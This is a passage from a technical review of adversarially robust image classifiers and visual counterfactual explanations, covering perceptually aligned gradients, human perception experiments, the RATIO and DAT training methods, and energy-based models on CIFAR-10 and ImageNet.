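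Tsipras and colleagues prove a version of this for support vector machines, a standard kind of linear classifier, when the weak features are slightly stronger (a mean of at least 0.04 with 10,000 of them). Ordinary training then gives more than 99% accuracy on clean data and less than 1% under attack, while adversarial training gives 95% in both cases. They also show that, in this example, any classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

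Something similar happens with real images, at least in a simple case. When linear classifiers were trained to tell a handwritten 5 from a 7, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that hardly correlate with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, which agrees with what Ilyas and colleagues later found when they filtered the features in photographs.

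The example depends on measuring change by l_∞. The l_2 distance puts the two reversals in the opposite order:

| Change | l_∞ | l_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every weak feature moves by 0.06 | 0.06 | 6 |
| The strong feature moves from 1 to −1 | 2 | 2 |

An attacker with an l_2 budget of 2 could always fool the classifier that uses the strong feature, but the classifier that averages the weak features would still be right about 84% of the time. Adversarial training with that budget would favour the weak features. This is awkward because many of the clearest pictures below come from networks trained against l_2 attacks.

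The awkwardness comes mostly from representing the strong feature as a single number. In a photograph, a visible trait covers many pixels. If drawing antlers took a change of 0.3 in 5,000 pixel values, its l_2 length would be about 21, compared with 2.6 for the invisible change that fooled the linear classifier. The invisible change is smaller in both distances, so training against small changes of either kind should discourage reliance on it. This argument is plausible, but Tsipras and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover it.

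Tsipras and colleagues reason that people ignore small pixel changes, so a classifier that also ignores them will resemble human vision more closely. This explains why invisible patterns lose their influence, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining patterns are meaningful parts of the class, since a grassy background is as visible as a deer's antlers. *MAGIC* (2022), a paper on generating images with a partly robust classifier, reports a different conjecture, from Kim and colleagues, that adversarial training keeps the gradients closer to the set of realistic images.

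### The first pictures

Tsipras and colleagues were among the first to notice the effect in deep networks. When they displayed the gradient of the loss as an image, it looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for robust ones. They credit Ross and Doshi-Velez with the related, earlier finding that penalising large input gradients during training made targeted attacks on digits and letters resemble the target class.

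They then ran PGD with budgets far larger than those used in training. They trained the Restricted ImageNet network at an l_2 radius of 1 and attacked it at a radius of 40. For CIFAR-10, they trained at 0.314 and attacked at 4.7. The altered images often looked like members of another class, whereas the same budget on an ordinary network produced noisy copies of the original. Training at the larger radii would have been impossible, because changes of that size can turn one class into another. Evidently, training at the small radius was enough to change which features the network used, and the effect extended well beyond that radius.

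Those attacks only pushed images away from the correct class. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found that pushing images toward a chosen class also worked. Raising the "zebra" score of a horse image added stripes. By raising class scores on one robust classifier per data set, they turned hand-drawn sketches of animals into realistic pictures, filled in missing parts of photographs, and generated new images from a blurry random starting point. They showed randomly selected examples throughout, which makes it less likely that the successes were rare.

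Raising the activation of a single hidden unit, instead of a class score, also added grass, sky or other recognisable features to a selected region. Some hidden units in robust networks apparently have clear meanings, although Browne and Swift had doubted that hidden units do.

The scores for these images are less clear than the pictures. The Inception Score is higher when a separate network classifies generated images confidently and the images cover many classes. On ImageNet, the images from Santurkar and colleagues scored 259.0, ahead of 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. On FID, where lower is better, they did much worse, with 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the images still being adversarial examples of a sort, which often raise other networks' confidence too. A second classifier's confidence is therefore poor evidence that people would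 see the target class. The ImageNet classifier used to make the images was only 45% accurate. This is more encouraging for explanations, because it shows that a network can produce recognisable features of a class without being very good at telling the classes apart.

### Counterfactuals on small images

Augustin and colleagues used the same kind of search to explain decisions. Their data sets included CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of equally small photographs of house numbers. For each starting image they ran 500 steps of Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, at l_2 budgets from 0.5 to 3. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, cats often acquired pointed ears, deer grew antlers, and cars and trucks got wheels. Additional training on images from outside the ten classes made little difference to these features, but on SVHN it produced digits with fewer artefacts.

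On both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, class-specific features already appeared at a budget of 1.0. A change of that size, spread evenly across the image, would shift each value by under 5 levels and hardly be noticeable. The same budget could instead change about 33 of the 1,024 pixels by a tenth of their range in every colour, which is enough to darken the tip of an ear. The visible features show that the robust network's gradient concentrates the change where it matters for the class.

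The classifier's decisions also become unreliable at a budget of about 1.0. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained at a radius of 0.5 classified only 38.2% of test images correctly when an attacker could change them by up to 1.0. Augustin and colleagues question whether classifiers should have to be robust beyond that distance, since the image's true class may have started to change by then. Results were less convincing on the larger images of Restricted ImageNet, where the target class was recognisable but misplaced features often revealed that the image was synthetic.

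### Do other people see the target class?

In all of the work above, the researchers themselves judged what the images showed. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, instead asked 119 people online. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine animal categories, such as dog, bird or crab. The researchers had altered the images using four networks with the same architecture, one trained ordinarily and three trained adversarially at l_2 radii of 1, 3 and 10. To move an image toward a chosen category, they used the budget form of the VCE search, with an l_2 limit on the change.

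With the network trained at radius 3 and a search budget of 30, people chose the target category 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. When the search aimed only to remove the original category, about 90% of answers no longer named it. Changes made using the ordinary network did not make people more likely to choose the target category, and neither did blending in part of a real photograph of the target class within the same budget. The result therefore depends on which changes the robust network selects, not just on adding target-class pixels.

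A budget of 30 moves each value by about 20 levels if spread evenly. That is easily visible, and two and a half times the l_2 distance of 12 that Boreiko and colleagues allowed for ImageNet counterfactuals. It is still small compared with the distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is typically about 130, and random noise of length 30 doesn't stop people from recognising the picture. The effect also held for other starting points. When the search began from photographs collected from the internet and social media, 55% chose the target. When it began from pure noise, 70% did, although some of the resulting images were unconvincing.

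The network trained at radius 1 was clearly less effective than the one trained at radius 3, and increasing the training radius to 10 brought no further gain. Networks trained against l_∞ attacks had a weaker effect on people than those trained against l_2 attacks, contrary to what one might expect from the simple model with one strong feature.

This is good evidence that the changes mean something to people who don't know what the search was for, but weaker evidence that the pictures are good. With only nine options, someone who sees a dog that looks slightly like a cat may well answer "cat", and four answers in ten still missed the target. People and networks also agreed only approximately. People needed about twice the budget to fail to identify the original category as often as a second robust network did.

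Other experiments complicate the contrast between robust and ordinary networks. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* describes a test in which people saw an image very briefly, then had to choose between its true class and the class targeted by an attack on several networks at once. They chose the targeted class more often than when the same perturbation was flipped upside down. Since flipping preserves the perturbation's size, the paper attributes the difference to its fit with the image. Faint changes can therefore sway people a little even when they don't look like anything.

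In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to make handwritten digits that two classifiers label differently, for instance one as 3 and the other as 7. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people, who disagreed about more than half of the images. A generator can evidently make images legible to people where the classifiers alone would not. But the uncertainty of one classifier, a network called VGG, had a correlation of only 0.08 with human uncertainty. Further training on human answers raised the correlation to 0.74.

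### Strengthening the true class to teach people

If the added features belong to the class, adding more of them to a correctly labelled picture should help people recognise it. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) tested this in experiments with 521 participants. They used a robust network to modify images, raising the logit of the correct class while staying within a limited l_2 distance of the original. The result is in effect a VCE whose target is the true class.

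In the first experiment, 62 people sorted pictures of animals into 16 categories after seeing each for only 17 milliseconds. They got 75% of the original photographs right and 84% of the versions strengthened with a budget of 20. Three common tools for improving contrast, lighting and colour had no significant effect on accuracy, although on average they changed the pixels more than the strengthening did. Accuracy improved most on difficult images. In one, the search blurred or nearly erased the buffalo standing behind an antelope, so part of the benefit may come from removing distractions.

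The second set of experiments asked whether people could learn from such pictures. Beginners learned to distinguish four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or benign and precancerous tissue from the colon. Most of the classes had invented labels, so their names gave nothing away. Participants received feedback during 128 training trials and then took a test on 40 new, unaltered images. The full method, called L-WISE, strengthened the early training images, weakened the effect from block to block, and also started with images that the robust network scored as easy. Talbot and colleagues tested the parts separately for the moths and skin lesions:

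| Training images | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, chosen at random | 47% | 38% |
| Strengthened, with the effect fading out | 58% | 45% |
| Strengthened, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Easy ones first, unaltered | 49% | 44% |
| The same easier selection, shuffled | 58% | 45% |
| L-WISE | 60% | 47% |

Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The second row matters most because those participants did better on ordinary photographs after learning from altered ones. They must have learned something present in real images, such as the wing spots that the search enlarged on one of the moths. This result goes further than the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, which showed only that altered images look like the target class.

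But an easier selection of unaltered images helped just as much, and combining the two methods did not significantly improve accuracy further. Talbot and colleagues suggest that both may work by making the relevant features clearer. The better test scores are also limited evidence, because the test images came from the same collections as the training images, and a spurious feature that goes with a class in both would have raised the scores too. The researchers have a related worry that the network might exaggerate how melanoma looks on pale skin, since the skin lesion collection consists mostly of pale skin. With large budgets, the search also turned benign moles into similar smooth blobs, hiding how varied they are.

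### Where robust networks and people disagree

Most of the human experiments started from a photograph and tested whether a robust network could change it in a direction that people recognise. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, instead looked for images that the networks would get wrong. They took four ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained to withstand l_∞ changes of 4/255, and searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that two classifiers confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 of these images, with ten people judging each image.

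Each classifier's answers matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The match rate stayed near 50% even for images on which all ten people gave the same answer.

The average over the four classifiers had to be about 50%, because exactly one of two classifiers that always disagree will match a person's choice. This makes those figures less damning than they seem. The more important result is that none of the four stood out. If one had shared people's category boundaries, it would have scored around 86%, as Reznik and colleagues confirmed in a simulation, and the others would have scored below 50%.

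Seventeen other robust classifiers give a fairer measure of ordinary agreement between classifiers and people, because they played no part in making the images. On average, they matched an individual participant's answers 67.3% of the time, while two participants matched each other 81.3% of the time.

Reznik and colleagues explain this by noting that adversarial training constrains the classifier's decisions only within a small distance of natural images and gives no direct guidance about where the boundaries should lie farther out. VCE searches usually go beyond that distance. For example, Gaziv and colleagues trained their best network at a radius of 3 and searched up to 30. Experiments show that class features regularly appear at such distances, but the training objective does not guarantee this, and a classifier may switch from "cougar" to "cheetah" well before or after people would.

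Whether the changes are visible and meaningful also depends on the objective of the search. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used a network model of vision to alter images so that they would excite selected sites in the visual cortex of three macaques. The sites responded strongly, although the researchers could barely see the changes. An image change can therefore have a large and predictable effect on a biological visual system without depicting anything a person could name.

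Increasing a classifier's robust accuracy may not bring its decision boundaries closer to people's. Reznik and colleagues found no significant relation between robust accuracy and agreement with human answers among the 17 additional classifiers. All 17 were trained for the same l_∞ threat model, so the result may not carry over to networks trained against l_2 changes.

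## Robustness on images outside the training classes

Adversarial training also sets no target for images that belong to none of the classes, such as a photograph of a chair given to a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose ten classes are all animals and vehicles. The classifier must still divide 100% confidence among those classes, and the sensible output would be about 10% each. Augustin and colleagues tested classifiers on images from six outside sources, including house numbers, classrooms and random noise. Confidence in the top class averaged 55.8% for their adversarially trained classifier and 62.0% for the ordinary one, so adversarial training reduced the problem only slightly.

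This overconfidence also affects VCEs. Anyone who sees "deer, 95%" under an altered picture will assume that it shows something deer-like. If the search started from the chair, the confidence may have reached 95% before any antlers or fur appeared, and the picture then explains very little. The same can happen when the search starts from a photograph of a cat, because the altered image can end up unlike anything in the training data.

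Augustin and colleagues' remedy, RATIO (Robustness via Adversarial Training on In- and Out-distribution), adds out-distribution images to the training data and penalises confident predictions on them, even after an attack. It combines two earlier methods with adversarial training.

### From outlier exposure to RATIO

All of these methods use cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which compares the classifier's confidences p with a desired distribution q over the K classes:

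L(q, p) = −Σ_k q_k log p_k

The published paper omits the minus sign. For a photograph of class y, the desired distribution e_y puts all the probability on that class, so the loss is −log p_y. For the chair, the desired distribution 1/K gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, the loss is smallest, about 2.30, when the classifier gives each class 10%. If it gives one class 91% and the others 1% each, the loss is 4.15. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit f_k is p_k − q_k, where q_k is the desired probability of class k, so a training step on the chair lowers the logits of classes above 10% and raises those of classes below it.

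Outlier exposure, a method from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, adds this second kind of loss to ordinary training:

min over θ of E_in[ L(e_y, p(x)) ] + λ · E_out[ L(1/K, p(x)) ]

E_in averages over the labelled training images and E_out over the out-distribution images. Ideally, the out-distribution images would cover all natural images. Augustin and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, as a stand-in. Outlier exposure works well on unaltered images, but a small targeted change to an out-distribution image makes the classifier confident again, for the same reason that such changes fool an ordinary classifier.

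ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), from Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, therefore looks for the worst image in a whole ball around each out-distribution image. The second term becomes

λ · E_out[ max over ‖z − x‖_2 ≤ ε_o of L(1/K, p(z)) ]

The original version of ACET used smoothed noise as its out-distribution and a slightly different loss. With Tiny Images, the task is much harder, and training often failed. On CIFAR-10, a larger network repeatedly assigned a probability of about 10% to every class, even for ordinary test photographs, so Augustin and colleagues had to use a smaller one. They never got ACET to work on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

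RATIO keeps ACET's second term and replaces the first with adversarial training:

min over θ of E_in[ max over ‖z − x‖_2 ≤ ε_i of L(e_y, p(z)) ] + λ · E_out[ max over ‖z − x‖_2 ≤ ε_o of L(1/K, p(z)) ]

The first term trains the classifier to predict the correct class throughout a ball around each training photograph. The second trains it to favor no class throughout a ball around each out-of-distribution image. Training was stable with both terms.

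The weight λ is the ratio of out-distribution to ordinary images expected in use. Each CIFAR-10 training batch contained 128 images of each kind, which corresponds to λ = 1. RATIO classifiers are so underconfident before temperature calibration because half of their training images had a target of 10% confidence in every class. The uncalibrated RATIO classifier had a calibration error of 20.0% on CIFAR-10 test images alone and 6.6% on an equal mixture of test images and randomly labelled out-distribution images. For the adversarially trained classifier, the same change of test data raised the error from 1.1% to 24.2%.

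Augustin and colleagues chose the two radii separately. On CIFAR-10, they set ε_i to 0.25 or 0.5 and ε_o to 1.0. On the larger images of Restricted ImageNet, they set ε_i to 1.75 or 3.5 and ε_o to 7. A large ε_i lowers accuracy because the classifier must assign the same class to a wide range of images around each photograph. The chair has no correct class, so its ball can be larger. But if the ball is large enough to include pictures with real antlers, training penalises the classifier for recognising them. Class-specific features appear at a distance of about 1.0 on CIFAR-10, so ε_o was probably close to the limit there.

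### How well confidence separates the two kinds of image

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen ordinary test image a higher top confidence than a randomly chosen out-distribution image. Suppose two test images score 0.9 and 0.6 and two out-distribution images score 0.7 and 0.3. The test image scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 75%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

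For the worst-case AUC, an attack first raises the classifier's confidence on each out-distribution image as far as possible within a given distance, here an l_2 distance of 1.0. Like robust accuracies, the measured values are upper bounds. Augustin and colleagues obtained these results on CIFAR-10 (all in per cent):

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l_2 radius 0.5 | AUC | Worst-case AUC |
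|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 1.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 8.7 |
| ACET | 94.1 | 52.3 | 94.7 | 81.9 |
| Adversarial, ε_i = 0.5 | 90.8 | 70.4 | 88.9 | 57.4 |
| Adversarial, ε_i = 0.25 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 92.7 | 42.0 |
| JEM-0 | 92.8 | 40.5 | 75.0 | 14.6 |
| RATIO, ε_i = 0.25 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 95.0 | 84.3 |

Outlier exposure has the best AUC on unaltered images, but after the attack, the out-distribution image gets higher confidence than the in-distribution image in more than nine out of ten pairs. Adversarial training on the ten classes helps against the attack but lowers the AUC on unaltered images below that of the ordinary classifier.

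Comparing the two classifiers with ε_i = 0.25 shows the effect of the out-distribution term most directly. RATIO loses half a point of clean accuracy, but gains 5.5 points of robust accuracy and doubles the worst-case AUC. The gain in robustness is surprising because the added images belong to none of the classes. ACET's robust accuracy of 52.3% is even more surprising, because its training never attacked CIFAR-10 photographs. Augustin and colleagues suggest that a network trained to ignore spurious features in one kind of image also ignores them in the other. They add that RATIO trains on more images, which reduces overfitting. Their results don't separate these two explanations.

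The results behind the 84.3% average also varied widely across the six sources. RATIO's worst-case AUC was 99.8% for uniform noise but only 73.0% for CIFAR-100, whose pictures look much more like those in CIFAR-10. RATIO therefore probably still fails fairly often to distinguish attacked pictures of other animals or vehicles from CIFAR-10 images.

JEM-0 comes from *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), which proposed training one network to both classify and generate images. Augustin and colleagues quote the paper's claim that the network doesn't confidently classify nonsensical images, but they could not confirm it. JEM-0's AUC on uniform noise was 11.8% even without an attack, so it was usually more confident about noise than about photographs.

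The gains are less consistent on the other data sets. In the next table, the smaller training radius is 0.25 for CIFAR-100 and 1.75 for Restricted ImageNet, and the larger one is twice that. Robust accuracy is measured against attacks within radius 0.5 for CIFAR-100 and 3.5 for Restricted ImageNet, and worst-case AUC against attacks within 1.0 and 7, respectively.

| Training | CIFAR-100: clean | robust | worst-case AUC | Restricted ImageNet: clean | robust | worst-case AUC |
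|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 96.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, smaller radius | 75.8 | 37.3 | 24.8 | 95.5 | 36.7 | 17.9 |
| Adversarial, larger radius | 70.6 | 43.2 | 29.9 | 93.5 | 47.7 | 38.9 |
| RATIO, smaller radius | 74.4 | 42.4 | 54.5 | 95.5 | 43.0 | 94.1 |

On CIFAR-100, RATIO's clean accuracy is seven percentage points lower than that of ordinary training, and its overall worst-case AUC is barely better than guessing. The result on uniform noise, 97.5%, raises that overall figure considerably. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, RATIO's AUC was 28.9%, slightly above the 27.3% for adversarial training with the larger radius.

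The result on Restricted ImageNet looks far better, but the test was probably easier. Tiny Images are too small for this data set, so Augustin and colleagues used the remaining ImageNet classes as the out-distribution in training. Those classes include cars, aircraft and food, which were also the subjects of three of the five test sources.

### What changes in the counterfactuals

On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the out-distribution term has little effect on the features that the search produces or on the confidence. As the attack radius grows, confidence in the true class falls at about the same rate with RATIO as with adversarial training at radius 0.5. JEM-0 did worse than both, adding some class-specific features but also many artefacts. On Restricted ImageNet, Augustin and colleagues again found neither RATIO nor adversarial training clearly better.

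Higher robust accuracy alone doesn't explain RATIO's cleaner house numbers. With ε_i = 0.25, adversarial training often produced strong distortions where RATIO drew digits, although their robust accuracies were close (63% and 65%). However, adversarial training with radius 0.5 also drew good digits, so a larger radius around ordinary images may have the same effect as the out-distribution term.

The methods differ clearly when the search starts from an out-distribution image. Augustin and colleagues took Tiny Images pictures not used in training and searched, at budgets from 0.5 to 3, towards the class that already had the highest confidence. With adversarially trained networks, the search often produced good features at the larger budgets, but confidence was already high at budgets where nothing recognisable had appeared. RATIO's confidence started low and rose gradually as the features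 emerged. With house-number classifiers, ACET's confidence sometimes stayed low at every budget because the search could not produce a digit. This is the right outcome, since the user can see from the low confidence that the budget was too small.

Augustin and colleagues support this with a plot of average confidence against attack radius, in which confidence stays low at small radii only for RATIO and ACET. They judged by eye when features became visible, so the evidence that confidence rises more slowly is stronger than the evidence that the rise matches what people see.

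RATIO also has failures, which the paper shows at length:

- Some out-distribution images still reached a confidence of 1.0 without any interpretable feature.
- Changing a car into a truck, or the reverse, could move the confidence from 0 to 1 while telling a viewer almost nothing.
- On Restricted ImageNet, new features often lay half-transparent over the old picture, and one image could acquire several dog heads.

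On CIFAR-100, the worst results were for the classes "girl", "woman", "boy" and "man". Tiny Images, the out-distribution, contains many pictures of people, and Augustin and colleagues suspect that RATIO did poorly on these classes because it was trained to have low confidence around those pictures. Anyone choosing out-distribution images has to check for overlap with the training classes, which gets harder as the number of classes grows.

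### RATIO against a more robust classifier

If l_2 robustness near the training images were all that mattered, the classifier with the highest robust accuracy should give the best counterfactuals. Boreiko and colleagues compared RATIO with GU, a much larger CIFAR-10 network that Gowal and colleagues had trained adversarially with extra data. They used the same l_2 budget of 2.5 for both:

| Classifier | Robust accuracy, l_2 radius 0.5 | ID score | OD score | Average FID |
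|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATIO | 79.9% | 12.2 | 26.0 | 19.1 |
| GU | 81.7% | 15.8 | 53.9 | 34.9 |

GU is slightly more robust, but its average FID is much worse. Nearly all the FID difference comes from the OD score, where the search starts from out-distribution images. This fits the idea that a classifier needs training on such images before it can turn them into convincing images of a class.

Boreiko and colleagues don't say explicitly which images they used for the OD score on CIFAR-10, but the out-distribution example they show comes from Tiny Images. If the others did too, RATIO had an advantage, because its training included attacks on images from that dataset. The two networks also differ in size and training recipe, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the out-distribution term.

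*Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more closely matched comparison of RATIO and adversarial training, using networks with the same design and almost equal robust accuracy. Yin, Zhang and colleagues changed pictures from Tiny Images towards a chosen class without a fixed budget and scored 50,000 results per classifier. On CIFAR-10, RATIO's FID was 21.96, against 28.41 for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, RATIO did slightly worse, with 24.17 against 23.59. The out-distribution term thus seems to improve the pictures somewhat on CIFAR-10, but by much less than the gap between RATIO and GU suggests, even though these searches also started from the kind of image RATIO was trained on.

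The same overlap affects some of the original evidence. Augustin and colleagues' out-distribution counterfactuals started from Tiny Images, and CIFAR-100, one of their test sources, is a labelled subset of that collection. The worst-case AUC doesn't depend on this overlap, though. For house numbers, which are unrelated to Tiny Images, it rose from 40.1% with adversarial training at radius 0.25 to 81.1% with RATIO. Lower confidence on images outside the training classes therefore looks like a general effect, but the advantage in picture quality may be partly specific to Tiny Images.

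Tiny Images' creators withdrew the dataset in 2020 because it contained offensive labels and images, and they asked researchers to stop using it. Anyone who wants to reproduce the CIFAR-10 results exactly needs an old copy, and using a replacement could change the results. Yin and colleagues still used Tiny Images in their CIFAR experiments.

### Energy as a second measure

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits, so it can be as high for an image outside the training classes as for a real member of a class. RATIO reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a real deer gets a logit of 7 for "deer" and 0 for each of the other nine classes, while an altered chair gets −5 for "deer" and −12 for each of the others. Both images have a deer confidence of 99.2%, although every logit is 12 lower for the chair.

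Energy-based models make use of the level that the softmax discards. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* defines one energy for an image together with a class, and another for the image alone:

E(x, y) = −f_y(x)

E(x) = −log Σ_y exp(f_y(x))

Low energy is supposed to mean a plausible image. For the deer E(x) is about −7, and for the chair about +5. Subtracting the two energies gives back the ordinary classification loss:

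−log p_y(x) = E(x, y) − E(x)

A VCE search can therefore gain confidence by making the image a more plausible member of the target class, which lowers E(x, y). It can also gain confidence by making the image less plausible overall, which raises E(x) but is no use as an explanation.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, used the energies E(x, y) and E(x) to explain why robust classifiers can generate images. During adversarial training, each attack on a training photograph finds a nearby image with high E(x, y), and the weight update then lowers E(x, y) there. Repeating this makes E(x, y) low and flat around real images, so a search that lowers it tends to stay near them. E(x), however, showed no consistent trend during training. Searches that raised the target logit, which depends only on E(x, y), produced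 better images than searches that raised the confidence, which also depends on E(x). This agrees with the overconfidence that Augustin and colleagues found, because nothing in adversarial training keeps E(x) high on images outside the training classes.

The standard method for training E(x) directly lowers the energy of real images and raises that of images the network generates. The network generates each image by starting from noise and repeatedly taking a small step toward lower energy, with some random jitter. This process is unstable and tends to give poor images. Korst and Asadulaev (2022), in *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling*, found that adding adversarial training made it more stable and lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 from 48.25 to 41.17.

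Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, measured how much an attack changes the energy of a CIFAR-10 image. The average change was 10.18 for an ordinary classifier, 5.93 for a JEM network and 1.46 for an adversarially trained one. They then trained a network to keep the energies of clean, attacked and generated images close together, which reduced the change to 0.89 and gave an accuracy of 68.76% against a standard set of attacks.

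### Dual adversarial training

Yin and colleagues replace the unstable step with an attack like the one in RATIO. Their method, dual adversarial training (DAT), adds a second loss to ordinary adversarial training:

−E_in[ log σ(−E(x)) ] − E_out[ log(1 − σ(−E(x_T))) ]

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. To make x_T, the training program takes an out-distribution image, picks a class at random and runs T steps that lower the energy for that class. On CIFAR-10, 40 steps of length 0.1 can move the image by up to 4, compared with RATIO's limit of 1.0. After these steps, a chair might look a little like a horse. The loss lowers the energy of real photographs and raises that of the altered chair image.

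RATIO and DAT both attack out-distribution images, but they train the network to respond differently. RATIO trains it to spread its confidence evenly over the ten classes on the altered chair, however much the chair now looks like a horse. DAT trains it to give the chair a higher overall energy, which requires the network to detect whatever still distinguishes the image from a real photograph. The next attack then has to remove that flaw too. In theory, the process ends when the network can no longer distinguish altered images from real ones, and real photographs then have an energy of zero. The proof assumes that each attack finds the lowest possible energy, which a few dozen steps don't guarantee.

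Yin and colleagues tested counterfactuals on CIFAR-10 by changing training photographs towards other classes at a range of l_2 budgets. They computed a separate FID for each target class, comparing its counterfactuals only with real images of that class. Unlike the usual score, this penalises a method for leaving a deer unchanged when the target class is horse. RATIO reached an average target confidence of 0.89 at a budget of 8, with an FID of 43.18. DAT reached a similar confidence at a budget of 4, with an FID of 25.53, so its counterfactuals were closer to the original images and more realistic.

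However, matching the classifiers by confidence may favour DAT. Yin and colleagues report that DAT is better calibrated than RATIO on CIFAR-10, and an underconfident classifier needs a larger change to reach 0.89 confidence. Calibrating both first, as Augustin and colleagues did, might narrow the gap but is unlikely to close it, since DAT also did much better at generating images when starting from out-distribution images, with an FID of 9.12 on CIFAR-10 against RATIO's 21.96.

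The improvement comes with almost no loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, where DAT reached 91.9% and RATIO 92.2%, but on CIFAR-100 clean accuracy fell from 71.6% to 65.8%. DAT also works on full ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Training an existing robust network for less than one extra pass through the images cut the FID from 15.12 to 6.87 without reducing robust accuracy, although clean accuracy fell from 64.9% to 61.3%.

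But DAT is generally worse than RATIO at separating ordinary images from out-distribution ones, and it is overconfident on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Better pictures evidently don't guarantee more reliable confidence. RATIO is the safer choice if users will rely on the confidence printed under a counterfactual, while DAT shows more clearly what the classifier associates with a class.

DAT doesn't strictly need an out-distribution collection. When Yin and colleagues started the attacks from random noise, accuracy and robust accuracy stayed the same, and image quality was reasonable, though better when the attacks started from real images. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) also avoids such a collection. It picks a random target class, runs a counterfactual search towards it from training examples of other classes, and raises the energy of the results while lowering that of real examples. The network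 thus learns to distinguish real examples from counterfactuals, and the correction weakens as the counterfactuals become more plausible.

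## Which kinds of robustness are enough

The classifiers compared so far mostly differed in several ways at once, such as size, training images and threat model. To isolate the effect of the threat model, Boreiko and colleagues adversarially trained seven CIFAR-10 networks with the same 18-layer design. They trained five against l_2 changes with radii from 0.1 to 1, one against l_1 changes and one against l_∞ changes, and ran the same VCE search on all seven.

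### How large the training radius should be

Judging by eye, Boreiko and colleagues found a radius of 0.1 too small. Radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 gave similar pictures, and at 1.0 more artefacts appeared again. The l_∞ network also produced artefacts, while the l_1 network gave the best pictures of the seven. These are the measurements for an l_2 search with a budget of 2.5:

| Training threat model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l_2 radius 0.5 | ID score | OD score | Average FID |
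|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_2, radius 0.1 | 91.6% | 61.8% | 21.3 | 47.2 | 34.3 |
| l_2, radius 0.25 | 90.8% | 66.5% | 18.2 | 44.7 | 31.4 |
| l_2, radius 0.5 | 88.8% | 68.6% | 16.3 | 47.1 | 31.7 |
| l_2, radius 0.75 | 84.8% | 67.7% | 15.0 | 49.6 | 32.3 |
| l_2, radius 1.0 | 80.6% | 65.3% | 13.7 | 50.1 | 31.9 |
| l_∞, radius 8/255 | 82.8% | 59.9% | 20.2 | 60.7 | 40.5 |
| l_1, radius 12 | 87.1% | 64.9% | 20.1 | 48.7 | 34.4 |

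Boreiko and colleagues say that the FID scores support their visual judgement, but they do so only partly. The l_∞ network is clearly the worst both by eye and by FID. The l_2 network with radius 0.1 scores worse than those with larger radii, but only by about three points, and the average score does not reflect the artefacts at radius 1.0. The l_1 network, their visual favourite, scores no better than the network they considered insufficiently robust. Above a radius of 0.25, the ID score keeps improving while the OD score gets worse, which the average hides.

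The visual ranking is based on only a few example pictures, so neither measure is enough to establish the finer distinctions. It does seem safe to conclude that a radius of 0.25 is enough on CIFAR-10, and that increasing it to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by ten points without any clear gain.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a reason why an intermediate amount of robustness might work best. At any photograph, one can split the classifier's gradient g into a part g_on, which points towards other realistic images, and a part g_off at right angles to it, which points away from the data manifold. Small random noise u changes the output f by about g·u, so on average

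E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≈ ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

where u_off is the part of the noise that leads off the manifold. The left side is small if the classifier reacts little to unrealistic changes, compared with its reaction to noise in general. The right side is small if the gradient points mostly towards realistic images. The two properties are therefore the same. If g_on has length 3 and g_off has length 4, the ratio is 16/25, or 64%. Shrinking g_off to 1 reduces it to 10%, and a search that follows the gradient will then produce far less noise.

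Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction. But real images hardly differ in the off-manifold directions, so a network can become insensitive to them without losing accuracy. A mild penalty should mainly remove g_off. A strong one also reduces g_on, and the network starts to lose sensitivity to features needed to tell the classes apart.

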